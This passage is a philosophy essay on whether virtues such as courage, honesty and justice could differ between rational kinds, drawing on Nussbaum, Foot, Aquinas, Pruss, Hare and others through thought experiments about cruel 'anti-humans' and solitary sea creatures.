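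She calls the first description of a virtue its thin definition. Courage, thinly defined, is whatever it is to be reliably disposed to act well in the face of danger. A thick definition specifies what acting well there consists in, and people can disagree about that while discussing the same thing. She compares this to thunder. People named the noise in the clouds before they knew what it was, so those who credited it to Zeus and those who now explain it scientifically have rival accounts of the same noise. In the same way, Aristotle's greatness of soul and Christian humility are rival accounts of the right attitude to one's own worth. Nobody can opt out of the part of life that a virtue concerns, since even a person who has never thought about courage still runs from danger or stands firm.

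One objection is that a single question may have several good answers, and Nussbaum accepts that it may. She expects debate to leave a few acceptable accounts, and thinks eliminating the rest would still be an achievement. One example of what could be eliminated is a law in the Greek city of Cyme that convicted a man of murder if his accuser could produce enough of his own relatives as witnesses. *Friendship as a Non-Relative Virtue* tries out the method by comparing Aristotle's account of friendship with a modern one.

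Another objection is that people in different cultures do not have the same experiences of fear, hunger or desire. Nussbaum grants that culture shapes all of these, and that the ancient Greeks, for example, did not think of sexual desire as we do. But she points out that people everywhere have much the same bodies, need much the same food, recoil from pain, know that they will die and begin life as helpless, hungry babies, which gives them enough in common to have a discussion.

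The objection that bears most on other species comes from Karl Marx, that some virtues may respond to conditions people could abolish. Aristotle defends private property partly because without it nobody could be generous, but a society without property might not need that sort of generosity. Nussbaum leaves this case open. She thinks other conditions are so central that a being without them would be engaged in a different search for the good. These include being mortal, depending on food and on other people, using practical reason and enjoying company. An immortal being would have such different virtues that she doesn't think it makes sense to count it as part of our inquiry. So Nussbaum's virtues are non-relative among human beings but can still be relative to the human kind.

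Anti-humans would share nearly all of our spheres. They die, get hungry, grow angry and have to divide things up, so their lives raise the question of justice, unlike the lives of Thompson's Martians. But a shared sphere gives them only the thin definition, and they could propose cruelty as their thick one. Nussbaum's method would at least let us debate that proposal with them, and they would find it hard to defend. Torture works only on creatures that hate it, so the anti-humans must include many who are desperate to escape what the others do to them, and who can say so. Their account of how to live with others would therefore fail by the responses of a large part of their own species. An anti-human might answer that male elephant seals flourish partly by fighting, even though it hurts them, but seals can't ask each other whether there is a better arrangement.

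### A solitary species

The spheres of a very different rational animal might overlap less neatly with ours. Imagine a species of large sea creature that lives for a thousand years. Its members live alone and meet only once every few decades, but they have developed a language by calling to each other through the water. The females scatter their eggs in the current and never see them again.

These creatures need courage, because sharks can kill them. But they have no children or city to defend, which for Aristotle are among the best occasions for courage, and they have far more life to lose. Suppose each visit to a feeding ground carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. A human being who went once a year for fifty years would have about a 95 per cent chance of surviving, while one of these creatures that went once a year for nine hundred years would have about a 41 per cent chance. So a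 risk that is sensible for us might be reckless for them. They could also be too cautious and hide in a cave for centuries. Foot suggested in 1978 that virtues correct bad tendencies that are common in a species, and excessive caution might be the tendency that their courage has to correct.

Honesty separates the theories more clearly. Foot's defence of promising depends on how much people need one another's future help, and these creatures hardly need any, so they might have no practice of promising. They would still have some use for truthful calls about sharks and food, and because they live so long, a liar's bad reputation could last eight hundred years. On Foot's approach, lying would probably be a fault in them, but a smaller one than it is in us. On Korsgaard's, it would be just as wrong for them as for us, however rarely they need each other, because a creature that deceives another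 is using it in a way that it could not agree to.

If food is plentiful and nobody works together, there is little to share out, so most questions of justice would not come up. But justice also includes leaving others alone. Foot held that rights against interference are generally stronger than rights to help, and a sea creature that never needs help can still be attacked in its cave. Each creature has good reason to want the others to leave it in peace. As with the anti-humans, it does not follow that each has good reason to leave the others in peace, particularly if it is stronger than they are.

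Parental care would not be a virtue in rational creatures that lay thousands of eggs and leave them. If a female lays ten thousand eggs in her life and the population stays the same size, on average all but two of the young die before they breed. The survivors manage without help, as caterpillars do. A human mother who left her baby on a beach would do something terrible, but one of these creatures that swam away from its eggs would be acting as sensible members of its species do. Since no one cared for it when it was young, it may not even have the feelings of gratitude and loss that Nussbaum traces to human infancy. But it can reason. If it learned that hatchlings suffer and found one trapped in a crack that it could easily widen, "we don't look after our young" would be a poor reason for swimming on.

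So rational kinds need not all have the same virtues, and the impossibility reply is wrong if it implies that they do. But the solitary creatures are not evidence for the critic's anti-humans. They lack a human virtue only where they have no use for it, and nothing in their way of life turns the opposite vice into a virtue. Their lack of parental care does not make it good for them to torment hatchlings. The critic needs a species whose members meet constantly, understand one another's pain, and reason well when they treat that pain as a reason to keep causing it. To rule that species out, one has to hold that pain is a reason for anyone who understands it to stop causing it, whatever kind of creature causes or suffers it.

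## Whether God supplies a standard above all kinds

If pain is a reason to stop for anyone who understands it, that reason cannot come from the natural ends of one kind of creature. Some Aristotelians who believe in God think it comes from God. They agree that a dog and a human being flourish differently, but they hold that every creature is good by resembling God, so God's nature limits what ends a rational creature could have. Aristotle's own god only contemplates, so likeness to him rules out very little. The God of Christian philosophers is also just and loving, so likeness to him would rule out more.

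### One goodness and many

Thomas Aquinas (about 1225–1274), the Dominican friar who did most to combine Aristotle's philosophy with Christian doctrine, makes the connection in *God's Goodness*, one of the questions that make up his *Summa Theologiae*. He says that something is good to the extent that it is desirable, and that each thing desires its own perfection, the full development of what it is. "Desire" here means any natural tendency, such as an oak's tendency to grow. Aquinas also holds that causes produce things like themselves, as fire makes other things hot. Since God is the first cause of everything, a creature's perfection is a likeness of something in God. So every creature, in seeking its own perfection, is in a sense seeking God.

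Aquinas says a human being can seek God knowingly, because a rational creature can know God. A dog cannot, but it perceives particular goods, such as a meal, that share in God's goodness. An oak perceives nothing, and Aquinas says a higher knower directs it to its end, though Aristotle saw no need for such a director.

Aquinas agrees with Aristotle that natural things do not get their character from separate Forms. A dog is good by its own goodness, which is in the dog. But this goodness is a likeness of God's, and so is the goodness of an oak or a person, which is why Aquinas says both that all things have a single goodness and that there are many goodnesses. In another work, in a chapter called *That God is the Good of all Good*, he concludes that nothing can be called good except so far as it has some likeness to the divine goodness.

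Aquinas considers the objection that things of different classes cannot be compared, since sweetness is neither greater nor less than a line. He replies that God does not belong to some other class but is the source of every class, and has all their perfections in a higher way, much as he thought the sun had heat in a higher way than a fire does. This explains how God can be better than a dog. To rank people above dogs, Aquinas also needs the claim that some creatures resemble God more closely than others.

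The step most open to doubt is the claim that effects resemble their causes, since a pot does not look like a potter. Aquinas could say that the pot resembles the potter's idea of it, but that would not help here. God could presumably have an idea of a cruel creature too, so the argument needs creatures to resemble God's own perfection.

### Three levels of inclination

In *The Natural Law*, another question of the *Summa*, Aquinas asks how many basic precepts there are. He uses "natural law" to mean the principles of conduct that people can grasp by reason. The first precept is that we should do and pursue good and avoid evil, and it has the same place in reasoning about action as the principle of non-contradiction has in other reasoning. He identifies the goods by looking at what people are naturally inclined towards, and he sorts these inclinations into three levels.

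Human beings share with all substances an inclination to keep themselves in being. A dog eats and runs from fire. People do the same, and in them the inclination gives rise to precepts about preserving life. Human beings share with other animals an inclination to mate and bring up young. A bitch suckles her puppies, and human parents educate their children for many years. On this view, a neutered dog has lost something his nature inclined him towards, whether or not he misses it.

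Aquinas reserves the third level for rational beings. People are inclined to know the truth about God and to live in society, so they should avoid ignorance and offending those they have to live with. Wolves and dogs also live in groups, so by society Aquinas presumably means a common life that its members order by reason.

In human beings, reason has to direct all three inclinations, including the first two, which a dog simply follows. Aquinas argues that because the rational soul is the form of a human being, everyone is naturally inclined to act according to reason, which he equates with acting according to virtue. Strictly speaking, only a rational creature has a natural law, since law is a work of reason.

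Aquinas holds that customs cannot change the basic principles of natural law. Julius Caesar reported that the Germans had once seen nothing wrong with banditry, and Aquinas says it was still against natural law. Particular rules have exceptions, though. People should generally return what someone leaves with them for safekeeping, but not if the owner means to use it against their country.

Another rational kind might feed and breed very differently from us, so its precepts at the first two levels could differ from ours. The third level should be the same for every rational kind, which might answer the anti-humans if its precept protected everyone. But the precept Aquinas gives there protects the people one has to live with, and anti-humans do not have to live with us. He also lists not harming others, without that restriction, as something nature inclines us to. A critic will ask how he knows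 that this inclination belongs to rational nature in general and not only to ours.

### If something nasty accorded with nature

In *Natural law and participation in God*, Alexander Pruss (2015) considers the objection that if the right thing to do is whatever accords with one's nature, then "something really nasty" would be right if it accorded with one's nature. He compares this with a familiar objection to divine command theory, the view that acts are obligatory because God commands them. Critics of that theory ask what would follow if God commanded something cruel. Defenders of the theory usually reply that God could not, and a natural lawyer can likewise reply that no rational being could have a nature that required cruelty.

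Pruss thinks this answer is correct as far as it goes, but he wants to know why such natures are impossible. There are indefinitely many nasty things a nature might have required, and it would look like too great a coincidence if all of them just happened to be impossible. Divine command theorists can answer that God is necessarily good, or necessarily loving. Pruss suggests that natural lawyers can say something similar, since they hold that a nature is a way of participating in God. Because of what God is like, no rational creature's way of participating could require nastiness. Perhaps God's being like that is itself a brute necessity, something that has to be so for no further reason, but one brute necessity is easier to accept than a great many.

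As Pruss notes, theorists who define goodness itself by God's choices cannot use the first explanation, since "God is good" would then set no limit on what God chooses. Participation raises a related worry, because if being good is just being like God, it seems empty to add that God is good. William Alston answered this in 1990 by comparing God to the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre. The bar was a metre long because it was the standard, not because it met some further one. The comparison shows that a particular thing can be a standard, but a bar of a different length could have served just as well. To conclude that no nature requires cruelty, a theist has to know that the standard is a loving God.

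Some theists would say that they know this by revelation. Others reason that a cruel being, however powerful, would not deserve the name of God. This second group is surer that cruelty is bad than of anything about God, and appeals to God to explain what it already believes. There is nothing wrong with that, just as there was nothing wrong with explaining why stones fall after everyone knew they did. But the explanation gives no new evidence to someone who doubts that cruelty is wrong for every rational being.

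Aquinas's treatment of nasty commands is more unsettling. In the Bible God orders Abraham to kill his innocent son, and Aquinas does not deny that God could give such an order. He says that everyone, innocent or guilty, dies by God's power, so a person who kills at God's command does no injustice. Similarly, God owns everything, so taking something at his command is not stealing. On this view the ban on murder still holds, because the killing is not murder. Robert Adams, a modern divine command theorist, thinks that people should instead refuse to believe that such a command comes from God. If a theist follows Aquinas here, the assurance that God will never require anything nasty is weaker than it seemed, since an act that looks nasty may turn out to be just.

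In the comments on Pruss's post, a reader asks about aliens with values very different from ours, and about an artificial intelligence that places no value on human lives. Pruss replies that such things, which he calls zombies, might exist and behave exactly as if they reasoned, but they would have no natural ends and so could not function well or badly. He says a creature that really had cruelty as its end is impossible, just as a water molecule with three hydrogen atoms is. The reader answers that this commits believers to claims about the psychology of aliens throughout the universe, and asks how we could know that we are not zombies ourselves.

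The reader is right that the comparison with water is too quick. Anyone who understands the chemistry can see that water has two hydrogen atoms because of what water is, but nothing so clear connects being able to reason with being kind. Pruss argues for the connection by claiming that an attitude counts as valuing something only if it is the sort of attitude that normally aims at what is really valuable. That would make the anti-humans' love of torture a malfunction or no valuing at all. But the argument assumes there is real value that is the same for every kind, which is what the critic wanted him to establish.

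### What may vary between rational kinds

Pruss allows norms to vary a good deal between kinds. Pruss (2018) rejects the idea that all rational animals belong to one species, because our nature also sets norms for our bodies, such as having two legs. Pruss (2019), in *Natural law*, suggests that beauty may also depend on the kind. A human being who gets no pleasure from a Monet has a defect, but a Klingon, a warlike alien from *Star Trek*, might have a defect if she enjoyed it. An essay published by the Henry Center, a Christian institute, similarly proposes that intelligent sharks might have had fewer obligations to their neighbours than we have, and intelligent bees more.

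In *Two kinds of norms*, Pruss (2022) distinguishes structural norms, which belong to rationality itself and bind any possible rational being, from nature-relative norms, which depend on what kind of rational being someone is. "Pursue good and avoid evil" is structural. Monogamy, which he takes to be a norm for human beings, is nature-relative, since other rational animals might naturally reproduce differently.

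Pruss offers a way to tell nature-relative norms from norms that hold for every kind. People should favour their parents over strangers to some degree. If that degree is exact, other possible norms would require slightly more or slightly less, and some other kind could have one of those. If it is vague, it is vague which of these norms is ours. Either way the norm has close variants, which Pruss treats as evidence that it is nature-relative. The precept to pursue good has no close variants, since adding "except when the good is an aesthetic one" produces a different and ugly rule.

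Pruss then applies the test to a case in which someone could stop a runaway trolley from hitting five people by pushing a large man in front of it. Pushing him is wrong if he is almost certain to die, but not if he is wearing padding so thick that his chance of being hurt at all is one in a trillion. There is a threshold somewhere between these cases, sharp or vague, with other possible thresholds close to it. Pruss used to think that the norms governing such cases applied to all rational beings, but he now thinks there could be rational beings for whom pushing the man to an almost certain death would not be wrong.

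That is a large concession, since many people regard this killing as a clear example of something nobody may do. It also leaves open how the test would classify cruelty. The weight a creature should give to a stranger's pain could be slightly higher or lower, so kinds could differ about it, as the sharks and bees do. Whether pain counts for or against causing it seems different, because the rule that it counts against has no slightly altered version, only an opposite. The ban on cruelty for its own sake therefore passes the test for a structural norm, but the opposite rule is just as simple, so simplicity cannot tell us which is true. The test also doesn't help with creatures like Harman's space beings, to whom our pain is no reason either way, since they might just be beyond the sharks at the far end of the scale of weights.

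Pruss announced in October 2019 that he was writing a book based on his Wilde Lectures, with the working title *Norms, Natures and God*. It was to argue that, after Darwin, an Aristotelian has to be a theist to be intellectually satisfied. The book does not appear to have been published by December 2026. His reply to the reader who asked about aliens gives part of his reasoning. He thinks evolutionary history can give a trait a function, but events millions of years ago cannot be part of what makes an act right today. If natures do not come from that history, something else has to account for them, and he thinks God is the best candidate.

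In *Plants, Animals, People, Aliens*, Marie George (2026) defends Aristotle's and Aquinas's view of living things against objections from modern biology. RealClearBooks' June 2026 review, *Plants, Aliens, and Aristotle*, is almost certainly about this book, and the reviewer thinks that reconciling fixed, God-given natures with evolving species is hard but probably possible. In the book's last section, George asks whether rational creatures with bodies live elsewhere in the universe and whether Christians should baptize them if they do. Aquinas had considered such creatures himself, as George (2001) describes in *Aquinas on Intelligent Extra-Terrestrial Life*. A theist can leave open whether they exist, but anyone who accepts Pruss's argument knows in advance that none of them are cruel by nature.

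### Hare's objection to deducing morality from nature

John Hare, who criticized Hursthouse's four ends, also believes in God, but he rejects deriving moral duties from human nature. In *God's Command* (2015) he argues that our natural inclinations are mixed. People are inclined to look after their children and also to favour their own group at the expense of outsiders, and nothing in the inclinations themselves shows which are good. Hare, a divine command theorist, thinks that God chooses commands that fit human nature, so that people who obey them live well, but that nobody could work out the commands from human nature.

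Hare takes this idea from John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan of the generation after Aquinas, who held that the duty to love God is necessary but that God could have given us different duties towards one another. In Hare's deliberately fanciful example, God could have commanded people to kill each other at eighteen and then brought the dead straight back to life. Human beings would be the same kind of creature but would have a different duty about killing. An Aristotelian can reply that killing people is wrong mostly because they stay dead. If they came back at once, the same concern for human life might lead to a different rule.

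Hare's criticism does not easily apply to Aquinas, who does not treat every inclination as a guide and expects reason to put them in order. In 1965 the American philosopher Germain Grisez went further and argued that Aquinas never deduced the precepts of natural law from facts about human nature. On his reading, reason grasps directly that certain things, such as life and knowledge, are good to pursue. If Grisez is right, Hare and Aquinas disagree mainly about whether God could have given human beings a different basic morality.

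Hare can answer the critic without denying that anti-humans are possible. Even if they loved torture by nature, they would do wrong by torturing if God had commanded them not to. But Hare also says that God's commands fit the creatures who receive them, and a ban on torture would suit anti-humans very badly if they flourished by torturing. To keep both claims, he would have to say that they would flourish better without torture, which is close to what Pruss says.

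### Foxes, wasps and demons

Aquinas considers a rational kind with a vicious nature in *Whether any demons are naturally wicked?*, an article of the *Summa* about fallen angels. One objection he lists is that God made the fox naturally sly and the wolf naturally rapacious, so he could also make demons naturally wicked.

In reply, Aquinas separates particular goods from good as such. A particular good may have some evil attached to it, as fire cannot burn without consuming something. Food is a particular good for the fox, whose way of getting it involves deceit. Slyness is not bad in a fox, he says, nor fierceness in a dog, because these traits are natural to them. A creature with an intellect, however, can think about good as such, and its will is directed to that. No evil attaches to good as such, so a rational creature cannot be naturally inclined to evil. He also compares a mind that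 misjudges what is good to a monstrous birth, because such misjudgment can occur but cannot be what the mind is naturally for.

The argument handles predators fairly well, but parasites are harder for it. Ichneumon wasps lay their eggs in living caterpillars, and the larvae eat their way out. Darwin wrote to the botanist Asa Gray in 1860 that he could not persuade himself that a beneficent God had designed them to do this. Aquinas could say that the wasp resembles God in being alive, in perceiving and in bringing others into existence, and that the caterpillar's death is an evil attached to these goods. This is consistent, but it means that a creature can be like God in the way proper to its kind and still live by slowly killing others from the inside. So if likeness to God excludes anti-humans, it must be because they are rational.

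Adams holds that a thing is excellent if it resembles God in a way that could give God a reason to love it. He requires more than resemblance because an anti-human may resemble God in having more knowledge and power than any human being. A torturer's power does not meet this condition, assuming that God is loving.

Aquinas's appeal to good as such is more promising, because he can say why the child's pain should matter to a creature of another kind. In his view, the child's good and the torturer's own good are both likenesses of the same God, so anyone who cares about good as such has a reason to care about the child's. Unlike a wasp, which cannot form the thought that things might go badly for the caterpillar, an anti-human understands that things are going badly for the child. Anti-humans might still have an inborn taste for cruelty, but cruelty could not be a virtue in them. Aquinas allows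 that some people are inclined by their bodily make-up to disordered passions, and he could say that a whole species has to struggle against one.

The argument depends on a particular reading of "good as such." Aquinas thinks people want whatever they want because it seems good to them in some respect, and this is as true of a torturer as of a nurse. In that sense, an anti-human already aims at good in general. To conclude that it is making a mistake, we must add that goodness is one thing, found in the child as well as in the torturer. A critic who thinks each kind has only its own good denies this. So the argument shows what a believer in a loving God can consistently say about anti-humans, and it gives the believer an explanation that Foot lacks, but it does not prove to anyone else that a cruel rational kind is impossible.

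### A standard without God

Pruss mentions that one could do without God by treating natures as ways of participating in Plato's Form of the Good. This requires a stronger sense of participation than most modern Platonists would accept, since the Form would have to shape what natures there can be. Aristotle complained that the Form would be useless to a doctor, but in this argument it would only have to exclude certain kinds of creature, not guide treatment.

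A more common position today is that there are objective moral truths that are not facts about nature and do not come from God. *The Moral Universe* (Cuneo, Shafer-Landau and Bengson 2024) develops a detailed version, and Erik Wielenberg defends another in *Robust Ethics*. According to the publisher's summary of Wielenberg's book, some ethical features of the universe do not depend on God for their existence (reprinted in exapologist 2014, *Wielenberg's Forthcoming Book on Non-Theistic Moral Realism*). Wielenberg accepts that the most basic moral truths have no further explanation.

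Pruss would object that this leaves too many brute necessities. But to explain why cruelty is wrong, a non-theist may need only one, that a creature's pain is a reason against causing it. This principle would make torture wrong for human beings, anti-humans and any other rational kind. The theist also leaves unexplained why God is necessarily loving. The theist may still have the better overall account if God explains much else, such as why there are any natures at all, but the wrongness of cruelty alone does not favor either view.

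The principle would leave much of Aristotle's view in place. What hurts a dog, or helps a child to thrive, would still depend on what dogs and children are. But the principle's authority over anti-humans could not come from their life form, which calls for the opposite, or from ours. An Aristotelian atheist who accepts the principle has to give up Foot's claim that we judge a will entirely by the standard of its kind, as we judge an oak's roots.
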